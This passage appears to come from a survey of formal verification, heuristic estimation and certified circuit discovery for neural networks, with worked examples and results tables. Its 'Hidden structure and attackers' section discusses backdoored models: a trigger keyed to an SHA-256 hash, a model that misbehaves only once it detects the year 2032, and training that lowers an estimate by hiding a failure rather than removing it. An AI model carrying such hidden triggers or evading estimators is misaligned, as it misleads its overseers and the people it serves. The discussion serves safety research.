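They found that this layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, and the next layer adds the rectangles up. Summing rectangles is a standard way to estimate an area, so the researchers could bound the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers. The computation this takes grows only with the number of possible values plus the number of units, and that sum is smaller than the number of weights.

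The bound is loose. Gross and colleagues report a proved error bound of 0.6, compared with a measured error of 0.04 and a baseline of 0.85, so the bound closes less than a third of the gap between the baseline and the measured error. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and in practice these errors largely cancel. Gross said that he and his colleagues don't understand why the network's choice of rectangles makes the errors cancel so well. In the proof, they have to assume that the errors don't cancel. This is a good example of how the method can contribute to interpretability, because the description of the integral sounds complete and only the attempt at a proof shows how much it leaves out.

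Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross studied networks that combine the elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as one followed by the other. Their explanation describes an idealised network whose symmetry guarantees the right answer with some margin. The proof bounds how far the trained network is from the idealised one. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about 30% of the time that brute force takes. The guarantee was weaker for the other networks.

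The saving is small in absolute terms, because there are only 120², or 14,400, pairs to check. Gross told Filan that checking the idealised network takes very little computation, and that essentially all of the proof bounds the difference between that network and the real one. The techniques for bounding this difference came from the study of a network that finds the largest of four numbers. They worked unchanged in both follow-ups, so they may be useful for other networks that rely on matrix multiplication.

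### Axioms for a mechanistic explanation

A proof of accuracy tests an explanation indirectly, through the quality of the bound the proof produces. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, instead list conditions that an explanation should meet. They treat an explanation as a series of steps, each matched to a part of the network. Each step should give nearly the same result as its part, both alone and when run after all the earlier steps. Replacing a part with its step should also change the network's output very little.

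They applied these axioms to a transformer that decides whether a list of simple logical clauses can all be true together. The axioms have to hold for most inputs rather than all, and the researchers estimated by testing how often they hold. The result is a statistical statement about the explanation, not a theorem about the network's accuracy. However, the method also checks the intermediate steps, so an explanation that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons would fail, even though it could pass a test of outputs alone.

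Gross made a related argument for measuring explanations by proof length. If researchers score an explanation only by whether it reproduces the network's behaviour, "the whole network" gets a perfect score. If they reward short descriptions, "it computes the maximum" scores very well, although it leaves out how the network does so. A short proof about a particular set of weights is harder to fake because it has to connect the description to those weights.

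### The case against scaling up

The obvious objection is that a network with one layer and 8,300 weights is very different from a language model. The main study leaves out ReLU layers and the rescaling steps between layers, and even so, its best short proof guarantees an accuracy 30 percentage points below the network's actual accuracy. In deeper networks, worst-case errors could grow through more multiplications. There is also no one-line definition of what a language model should do.

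Gross largely accepts this for current models. He told Filan that he does not expect useful short proofs about the models companies deploy, beyond proofs that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few nearly identical ones. He sees no fundamental obstacle to short proofs where the stakes are high enough for a developer to retrain the model until it fits its explanation, though he expects this to be very difficult. The project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and has become mostly a way of measuring explanations. He said that current work in mechanistic interpretability does very badly by that measure, partly because it usually explains a small part of a network on a small set of inputs.

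Gross argued that even without a specification of safe behavior, a weak property can be worth proving. A proof that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks "print" would also rule out an attacker running arbitrary code on the machine, since that code could print a page. For a language model, the property might be that a second model never flags its outputs as dangerous. Proving this would not establish that the model is safe, but a short enough proof would reveal which mechanisms keep the outputs acceptable, and people could then judge those mechanisms. Filan pointed out that this assumes a lot, because if short proofs about powerful models are so informative, that is a reason to doubt that anyone will find them.

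Gross's other reply is that AI systems could find the proofs. People spent months finding them for these small networks, but the search doesn't count towards a proof's length, and a computer can check a formal proof whoever wrote it. If an AI system explains a network in words, it may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. If it has to supply a proof instead, the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof show how good the explanation is. Gross predicted that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It did that July, and AI systems have since solved famous research problems.

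This progress makes a shortage of skilled provers a much weaker objection than it was in 2024, but it does not show that short proofs exist. If a network's errors stay small only because of millions of coincidences, no prover can summarise them, and a valid proof may have to check them one by one. Better provers would help to settle whether a short proof exists, because repeated failure by a very strong system would suggest that there is none.

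For critical tasks that need guarantees, Gross would rather have a model write a provably correct program than do the task itself, which is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. In early 2025, he thought that models could already reason well enough for most such proofs and that the remaining problems were mainly engineering. Proofs about software have typically been 10 to 100 times as long as the program, and proof assistants can slow down drastically on long proofs. In his doctoral research, Gross estimated that one proof would take more than 4,000 millennia to check. If a neural network has to do the task, he recommends using what people learn from the network to build a simpler version from scratch, and proving the properties of that version instead.

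## Replacing proof with heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that supported the work on the maximum-finding network, proposes estimating a network's small errors, whereas the short proofs assumed that they all add up. Its researchers want to use an explanation of a network to estimate how often the network fails, and they accept that a later discovery could change the estimate.

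The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) mainly argues that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we expect a tenth of them to be 0, but nobody has proved it. A proof about a large network would face the same difficulty with every part that the explanation of the network leaves out. The centre tried heuristic estimates on the maximum-finding network, using an explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

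### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind these estimates. If we know how likely A and B are but nothing about how they are related, we multiply:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)

If someone later points out a connection, we revise the estimate.

Suppose a network has two outputs, and each is large for 1% of inputs. The rule estimates that both are large for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs. Someone then studies the weights and finds that both outputs depend on the same hidden unit. The unit is on for 10% of inputs, each output is large for 10% of those, and neither is ever large when the unit is off. If we assume independence only among the inputs that switch the unit on, the estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The difference, 0.0009, is the covariance of the two events,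 a measure of how much they occur together.

A closer look might reveal another unit that always pushes one output down when it pushes the other up, so that the two outputs are never large together. The right answer would then be 0, and finding the shared unit, though correct, would have moved the estimate further from the right answer. Christiano and colleagues expect that a valid new argument will sometimes make an estimate worse, however good the estimator is.

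Mathematicians already use heuristic estimates, for example to count pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 were prime independently, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, or about 5,200 below a million. Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. The true count is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are prime more often than those near a million.

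The same rule fails for primes that differ by 1. It predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The predicted probability did not account for the possibility of an unnoticed connection like this one.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn this reasoning into a program, which they called a heuristic estimator. Unlike a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and leaves the statement undecided if the proof is invalid, a heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a number. The researchers listed six properties an estimator should have, and knew of none that had them all. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, irrelevant arguments should change nothing, and a proof that a quantity is at least 0 should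 keep its estimate at or above 0. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates were predictably 10% too low, for example, it should already have raised them.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

An explanation can fit any behaviour if it contains enough detail, so the centre needed a way to tell good explanations from long lists of facts. Its method, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The total is

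total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly its length, counted as the number of yes-or-no facts that had to turn out a certain way.

The centre's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each process all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as a coin landing heads 256 times in a row.

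| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, not AND | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates match between the halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. This saves 15.08 bits of surprise, but the pattern takes 15 bits to state, so on its own it gives a net saving of only 0.08 bits. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the halves must be TRUE and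 no surprise remains.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but it need not be. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, the best explanation might be a table of those facts. The score also indicates when to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Counting bits is easy for gates that could have been either AND or OR, but it is much less clear how to do it for the weights of a trained network, where someone has to decide which values would have been unsurprising.

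### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating how often a language model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have found no examples and estimated 0.

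Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that favours such inputs, then correct for the alteration. For example, an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution counts as 1/1,000 of an example. One method adjusts each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk, changing one token at a time, and can find combinations of tokens that work together.

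The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity, so they can estimate the probability of a rare output even if it never appears in the samples. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The second method records the activations just before the final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

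The table shows typical error factors, converted from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant guess for all tokens, in place of sampling | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
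| Search, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Search by random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

All four methods did better than the constant guess, but searching for inputs worked best. The figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens of known probability. Nobody would have those probabilities for a failure too rare to measure.

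Recombining activations became more accurate with more samples, but levelled off at a worse accuracy than searching, because it treated the two parts as independent when they were only uncorrelated. In the two-input network from the first section, for example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are uncorrelated if x1 and x2 vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The sum exceeds 1.5 for an eighth of inputs, and the difference exceeds 0.5 for an eighth. If the sum and difference were independent, both would happen for 1/64 of inputs, but they never happen together, because that would require x1 > 1. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that in language models this error mainly makes the estimates for rare events too high.

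The same paper reports that searching often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had anticipated this problem with the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. They also point out that adversarial training, which searches for bad inputs and trains the model on them, is already common, while extrapolation might offer a new way to make failures rarer.

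The failures studied in the experiments are very different from those that worry safety researchers. The experiments cover single tokens, which a developer could filter out, while a serious failure would probably involve a long series of actions. The inputs were also mostly nonsense, because each token was drawn independently.

### Reading averages from the weights

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Every network should have an explanation of about its own size that lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from test runs. The explanation can be in a formal language that no person could follow.

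The researchers expect such an estimator to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

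Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the goal for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of ordinary layered networks with random weights, as before training.

We can calculate the two-input network's average output without running it. Suppose each input independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit's total then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and the average of ReLU over that distribution is 0.564. The average output is therefore 0.564 − 0.564 + 0.5 = 0.5. An estimate from running the network on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.01.

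In deeper networks, the totals no longer follow exact bell curves, because they combine the outputs of earlier ReLU units. The researchers' algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, a family of statistics that includes means, covariances, and measures of how three or more units vary together. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and ignores any above a chosen order, in effect assuming that more complicated relationships between units don't matter.

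For a network with n units per layer, sampling to within an error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². The researchers proved that their algorithm needs only n/ε², averaged over random weights. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε, and polynomials in place of ReLU units. In tests on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

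The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU step with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and allowed about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every other method the researchers tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

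These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. The researchers also trained a small network to imitate another by minimising the estimated error between them, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

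The biggest obstacle is that useful networks are not random. Training can make particular high-order connections important, and the algorithm ignores most of those. The centre proposes building an explanation that records which connections to track, and updating it at every training step. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also list very deep networks, narrow networks and real-world data as open problems. Their method needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the text people send to a language model.

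The centre has also opened the problem for random networks to the public in a 2026 contest run with AIcrowd. It is hard to tell how far the entrants got. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published methods, mentions one contestant who found that 864 of the 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and that nearly all of those 864 had no public description.

### Hidden structure and attackers

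Unlike a sound verifier's proof, a heuristic estimate can be wrong because the explanation behind it is wrong. *Competing with sampling* does not require the estimator to check the explanation, and says that in some cases the estimator can only trust it. The estimator can also decline to generalize from test results. Suppose the explanation implies an average output of 0, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. According to the Alignment Research Center, it should count those 100 outputs but still assume an average of 0 for the remaining inputs, because it has no structural reason to expect them to behave the same way. An ordinary tester would conclude that the explanation had missed something.

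Sampling also provides a confidence level, which heuristic estimates lack. If a network passes 3 million random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in a million such inputs, whatever its internal structure. A heuristic estimate of one in a billion could be completely wrong if the network contains a connection that nobody has noticed.

Even a correct estimate can be useless against an attacker. Suppose someone trains a network to misbehave only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a certain value. Estimating the probability of misbehavior at 2⁻²⁵⁶ would be about right for random inputs, but the person who planted the trigger can set it off at any time. A verifier would have no realistic chance of finding the trigger either, but a sound one would return "unknown" instead of a reassuringly low probability.

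Training a network to lower its estimate creates a similar risk, because training may find weights that make the estimator miss the failure instead of weights that remove it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues think that handling networks chosen by an adversary will probably require a record of how the adversary chose the weights.

Supporters of the approach reply that the alternatives fail on the cases that matter most. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests might never include a convincing sign of that date. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate over a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. A developer could then train the model to reduce the estimate,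 even if nobody had ever seen the failure.

Supporters are right that no one can currently prove much about the general behaviour of a large language model, and that sampling misses rare failures. But nobody has a heuristic estimate for such a model either. The best results are for untrained networks. In the tests on trained language models, searching for bad inputs worked better than extrapolation. The case for heuristic estimates therefore depends mostly on future progress.

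Paul Christiano returned to the centre as executive director in 2026 and explains why in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but sees a less than 50% chance that explanations of neural networks are practical to find. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks the work is worth pursuing because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and because the centre may well find out within 6 to 12 months if the approach fails.

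David Matolcsi, who worked at the centre for just over a year, is more sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that any method for finding explanations must decide how much effort to spend on each part of a model's behaviour, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply from the centre's side says that its plan is now more concrete and no longer seems to need this step. The centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) likewise says his account predates much of the current agenda. The reply's claim can't be tested until the centre has a method that works on trained networks.

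### What an estimate would justify

Suppose a future method estimated that a language model would cause a certain kind of failure on one input in a billion. A developer serving a billion requests a day should then expect about one failure a day. If the method was typically off by a factor of 5, as the best method was for Wu and Hilton's four-layer model, the plausible range would be from one failure every five days to five a day.

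That conclusion would apply only to requests drawn from the distribution used for the estimate. If no request was more than 1,000 times as likely in practice as in that distribution, the expected number of failures could be up to 1,000 times as high as estimated. No such limit applies to an attacker who knows a trigger and sends it repeatedly. The estimate also wouldn't show that the model's response to any particular request was safe.

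A high estimate would be easier to act on than a low one. If a high estimate were wrong, the developer would have delayed a release or searched for a problem that didn't exist. A wrong low estimate could lead the developer to release a dangerous model, so developers should give low estimates little weight unless people have searched hard for connections that would raise them.

Proofs could make a heuristic estimate more reliable by replacing some of its assumptions. For example, a verifier might prove that a harmful output is possible only when three particular units are all on, and a heuristic method could then estimate how often that happens. Because the proof would rule out other routes to the harmful output, the estimate could be wrong only about how often the three units are on together.

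Developers could also test a method on more common outputs, where sampling gives the right answer. Good results would be evidence that the method works for rare outputs that arise in the same way. They would be much weaker evidence that it works for a model that misbehaves only in 2032, because the part of the network that recognises the date might not affect any of the common outputs.

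## Finding circuits that provably match an image classifier

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to decide which parts of an image classifier belong in a circuit, so that the circuit's output provably stays close to the network's. Requiring proof limits the method to small networks and small sets of inputs, while heuristic estimates give up proof to handle larger networks.

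### How researchers usually test a circuit

Researchers usually look for a circuit by ablation, as in the tests on the maximum-finding networks. They remove parts, such as single units or convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan the whole image), by replacing their outputs with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. The remaining parts count as a circuit if they still give roughly the same output as the full network on a set of example inputs.

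The result can depend on which value replaces a unit's output. At (0.8, 0.2), the second unit of the two-input network outputs 0.6, and the network outputs 0.9. Replacing the unit's output with zero raises the network's output to 1.5. Replacing it with the unit's average output over the unit square, about 0.17, raises the network's output to 1.33. Replacing it with the unit's output at (0.9, 0.3), which is also 0.6, changes nothing.

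*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value, since it isn't necessarily neutral for a network. Averages are also a problem because they can put the network into a state that no real input produces. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), replacing neurons' values with zeros led to completely different conclusions about those neurons than replacing them with values from other inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that the choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

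The usual score is also an average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

(average for the circuit − average with everything removed) / (average for the network − average with everything removed)

where the averages are of some measure of the output over the examples. A perfect circuit scores 1, but so does a circuit whose output is 1 too high on half the examples and 1 too low on the other half.

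### Two guarantees over a region

Hadad and colleagues replace the average with a worst case. Their first guarantee, input robustness, fixes the replacement values and lets the input vary. If G is the network and C the circuit, then for every input z in a region Z,

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

The region is a box of radius ε around each of a few example images, and δ is the largest difference the user will accept.

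Setting the second unit of the two-input network to zero leaves the circuit ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.5, which exceeds the network's output by ReLU(x1 − x2). The circuit and the network agree exactly at (0.4, 0.6). With ε = 0.15, x1 − x2 is at most 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so the circuit is input-robust for δ = 0.1. With ε = 0.3, the gap can reach 0.4, which a test at (0.4, 0.6) alone would not detect.

The second guarantee, patching robustness, fixes the input x and lets the replacement values vary. They can be any values a that the removed parts take together when the full network runs on some input in Z:

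|f_C(x | a) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ

This avoids an arbitrary choice of replacement, but the test can be weak when the region is small. Around (0.8, 0.2) with ε = 0.05, the second unit's output stays between 0.5 and 0.7. Replacing its actual value of 0.6 with any value in that range changes the network's output by at most 0.1, so the circuit without the unit passes for δ = 0.1. Passing means only that the unit's output varies too little in this region to matter. The unit may still be essential, since setting it to zero changes the network's output by 0.6. If the region shrinks to the single point x, every circuit passes, including an empty one.

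### Running the network and the circuit side by side

Hadad and colleagues give the verifier the network and the circuit as one combined network, much as Xie and colleagues did with a classifier and a detector. For input robustness, they make a copy of the network in which the removed parts have constant outputs. The original and the copy receive the same input, and the combined network returns both sets of scores. For the two-input network, the verifier searches the box for values of x1 and x2 such that

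- y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5
- y′ = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.5
- y′ − y > δ or y − y′ > δ

If there are none, the match holds everywhere in the box.

In the combined network for patching robustness, the full network receives an input z that varies over the region, and the circuit receives the fixed image x. Extra connections carry the outputs of the removed parts from the full network into the circuit. The verifier then compares the circuit's result with the precomputed f_G(x). To prove both guarantees at once, the method uses three copies: one supplies replacement values, one runs the original network and one runs the circuit.

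Such comparisons can be hard. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that leading verifiers of the time struggled to prove even that two identical networks were the same. For example, interval bounds put the two-input network's output between −0.5 and 2.5, so a verifier that bounds two copies separately can prove only that they differ by at most 3. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues instead reason directly about the difference between a network and a pruned version of it. This approach might suit circuits well, since a circuit is a kind of pruned network, but Hadad and colleagues used the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN.

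### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network always matches itself, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves out part of the network. Hadad and colleagues search for small circuits by running VeriX's deletion algorithm on the network's parts instead of on pixels, starting from the last layer.

They illustrate what "minimal" can mean with a toy network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

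- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = 0

where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six parts with ⊕. Two equal values cancel, so the output is x2. A circuit matches if it also gives x2 for every input.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides matching | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single part breaks the match | {v1, v6} |
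| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the match | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | {v1} |

The locally minimal example contains two unnecessary parts, v2 and v3. Removing both leaves the right answer, although removing v2 alone leaves x2 ⊕ x1, which is wrong. Hadad and colleagues offer {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal because removing any one of its parts breaks it. {v1, v6} is quasi-minimal without being locally minimal, because removing v1 breaks it but removing v6 doesn't.

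Stronger kinds of minimality take more queries. For a network of 34 units, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about six queries. It grows or shrinks the block of removed units until the circuit still matches the network but removing one more unit would break the match. One pass of the deletion algorithm takes 34 queries. Repeating the pass until no more units can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but can take up to 595 queries.

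### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the worst case for ordinary layered networks. Determining whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that matches it on one input is NP-complete. Requiring a match on every possible input makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. A program can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs is a verification problem, and the search may have to go through exponentially many circuits.

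Adolfi and colleagues found that finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallow, and so is finding one close to the smallest size. But a program can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input. They argue that popular tools, which remove one part at a time, mostly find circuits of this kind. That would explain why these tools often return circuits that have unnecessary parts, or that match on the test examples but fail elsewhere. Trained networks could be easier than the worst case, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

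### Monotonicity and a lower bound on size

A matching test is monotonic if adding parts to a matching circuit never breaks the match. VeriX's test is monotonic because fixing more pixels leaves fewer ways to change the prediction. The toy network's test is not, since {v1} matches but {v1, v2} does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, one pass of the deletion algorithm gives a subset-minimal circuit.

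Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on circuit size, through a duality like the one between explanations and adversarial examples. A blocking set is a group of parts that no matching circuit can leave out entirely. Suppose a program finds the blocking sets {a} and {b, c}. Every matching circuit must contain a and either b or c, so it has at least two parts. If the verifier confirms that {a, b} matches, no smaller matching circuit exists. In general, the program finds as many blocking sets as it can, then uses a solver to find the smallest set that includes a part from each.

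To find a blocking set, the program removes a group of parts from the full network and checks whether the match breaks. This check is valid only if the test is monotonic. In the toy network, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the match, so this check would imply that a circuit needs all five, even though v1 alone is enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test that requires both input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, which is easy to arrange. The network's activations must also be "closed under concatenation". This means that if some parts of the network can take certain values on one input, and other parts can take certain values on another, a single input in the region must produce all of those values.

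In an ordinary network with several hidden layers, the second condition holds only if every layer after the first is constant throughout the region. The first layer's outputs determine the second layer's, so no input can combine one image's first-layer outputs with any second-layer outputs but that image's own. The digit classifier in the experiments has two hidden layers, so the theorem almost certainly doesn't cover it. The proofs that its circuits match still hold, but without the theorem, the claims about minimal size aren't guaranteed.

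A test would be monotonic if each removed part could independently take any value in an interval, and that interval contained every value the part might compute from values in the other parts' intervals. The verifier would then have to allow for combinations of values that the network never produces, so the circuits would probably be larger.

The experiments still give the lower bound some support. For 50 images of digits, the researchers looked for blocking sets of up to three units, a search that can take up to 6,579 queries per image. The deletion algorithm never found a circuit smaller than the bound, and some of its circuits matched the bound exactly. The researchers excluded one case in which the program returned an empty circuit.

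### Results on four small networks

The main experiments used a digit classifier with 34 units, including the ten outputs, and three convolutional networks, where each part is a filter. The convolutional networks were a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 photographs, a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB), and a version of TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing network. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues used three images that the network handled well, all from one class if the network was a classifier. They compared the certified circuits with those the same deletion algorithm found when it checked the match only on the three images.

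The first table covers input robustness, with removed parts set to zero. The fourth column gives the share of sampled circuits that stayed within δ throughout the region. The figure for certified circuits is 100% by construction.

| Network | Parts | ε | Sampled circuits that kept their match | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
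| MNIST digits | 34 | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB signs | 48 | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but they take thousands of times longer to find. On CIFAR-10, the average time rose from 0.23 to 2,971 seconds, or about 41 seconds for each filter the program tried to remove.

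The sampled circuits were unlikely to do well in this comparison. The deletion algorithm keeps removing parts as long as the difference on the three images is below δ, so the final difference tends to be just under δ. With δ = 2, a circuit that differs from the network by 1.95 on an image can fail after a tiny change to the image. This would explain why most of the traffic-sign circuits failed at ε = 0.001. A fairer baseline would have also tested altered copies of the images, or sampled with a stricter limit and certified only the final circuit. Either might have come much closer to the certified results in far less time.

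The second table reports patching robustness. The sampled circuits came from tests that used zeros or averages as replacements, and the verifier then checked those circuits against every replacement the region allows.

| Network | ε | Kept their match, zeros | Kept their match, averages | Parts in sampled circuits (zeros, averages) | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
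| MNIST digits | 0.01 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB signs | 0.005 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 s |

These percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier timed out, which happened in 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. The certified digit circuits are smaller than the sampled ones, and at ε = 0.005 they shrink to 11.3 units, compared with 19.9 for zeros. This is consistent with patching robustness being a weak requirement in small regions, where the removed parts keep nearly their original values.

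The regions are very small. According to Geng and colleagues' measurements, a box of radius 0.01 around an MNIST image contains no other image of the same digit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of about 0.004, so a box of radius 0.001 around an image of a traffic sign contains no other image that such a file could store.

Circuits for larger regions keep most of the network, so they explain little about it. At ε = 0.05, the certified digit circuits contained 28.8 of the 34 units on average. At ε = 0.01, the input-robust TaxiNet circuits contained 7.9 of the 8 filters.

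### When a proof about the circuit holds for the network

Like a surrogate with a proved error bound, a certified circuit can pass a property on to its network if there is enough margin. If the circuit's output is at least t + δ throughout the region, then for every z there,

f_G(z) ≥ f_C(z) − δ ≥ t

so the network's output is at least t. In the two-input example around (0.4, 0.6), with ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the circuit's lowest output is 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1.2. The network's output is therefore at least 1.1, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the answer is positive throughout the box.

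A classifier needs a larger margin because it compares two scores, and both can be off by δ. If the circuit scores class k above class j by a margin m, then

f_G,k(z) − f_G,j(z) ≥ (f_C,k(z) − δ) − (f_C,j(z) + δ) = m − 2δ

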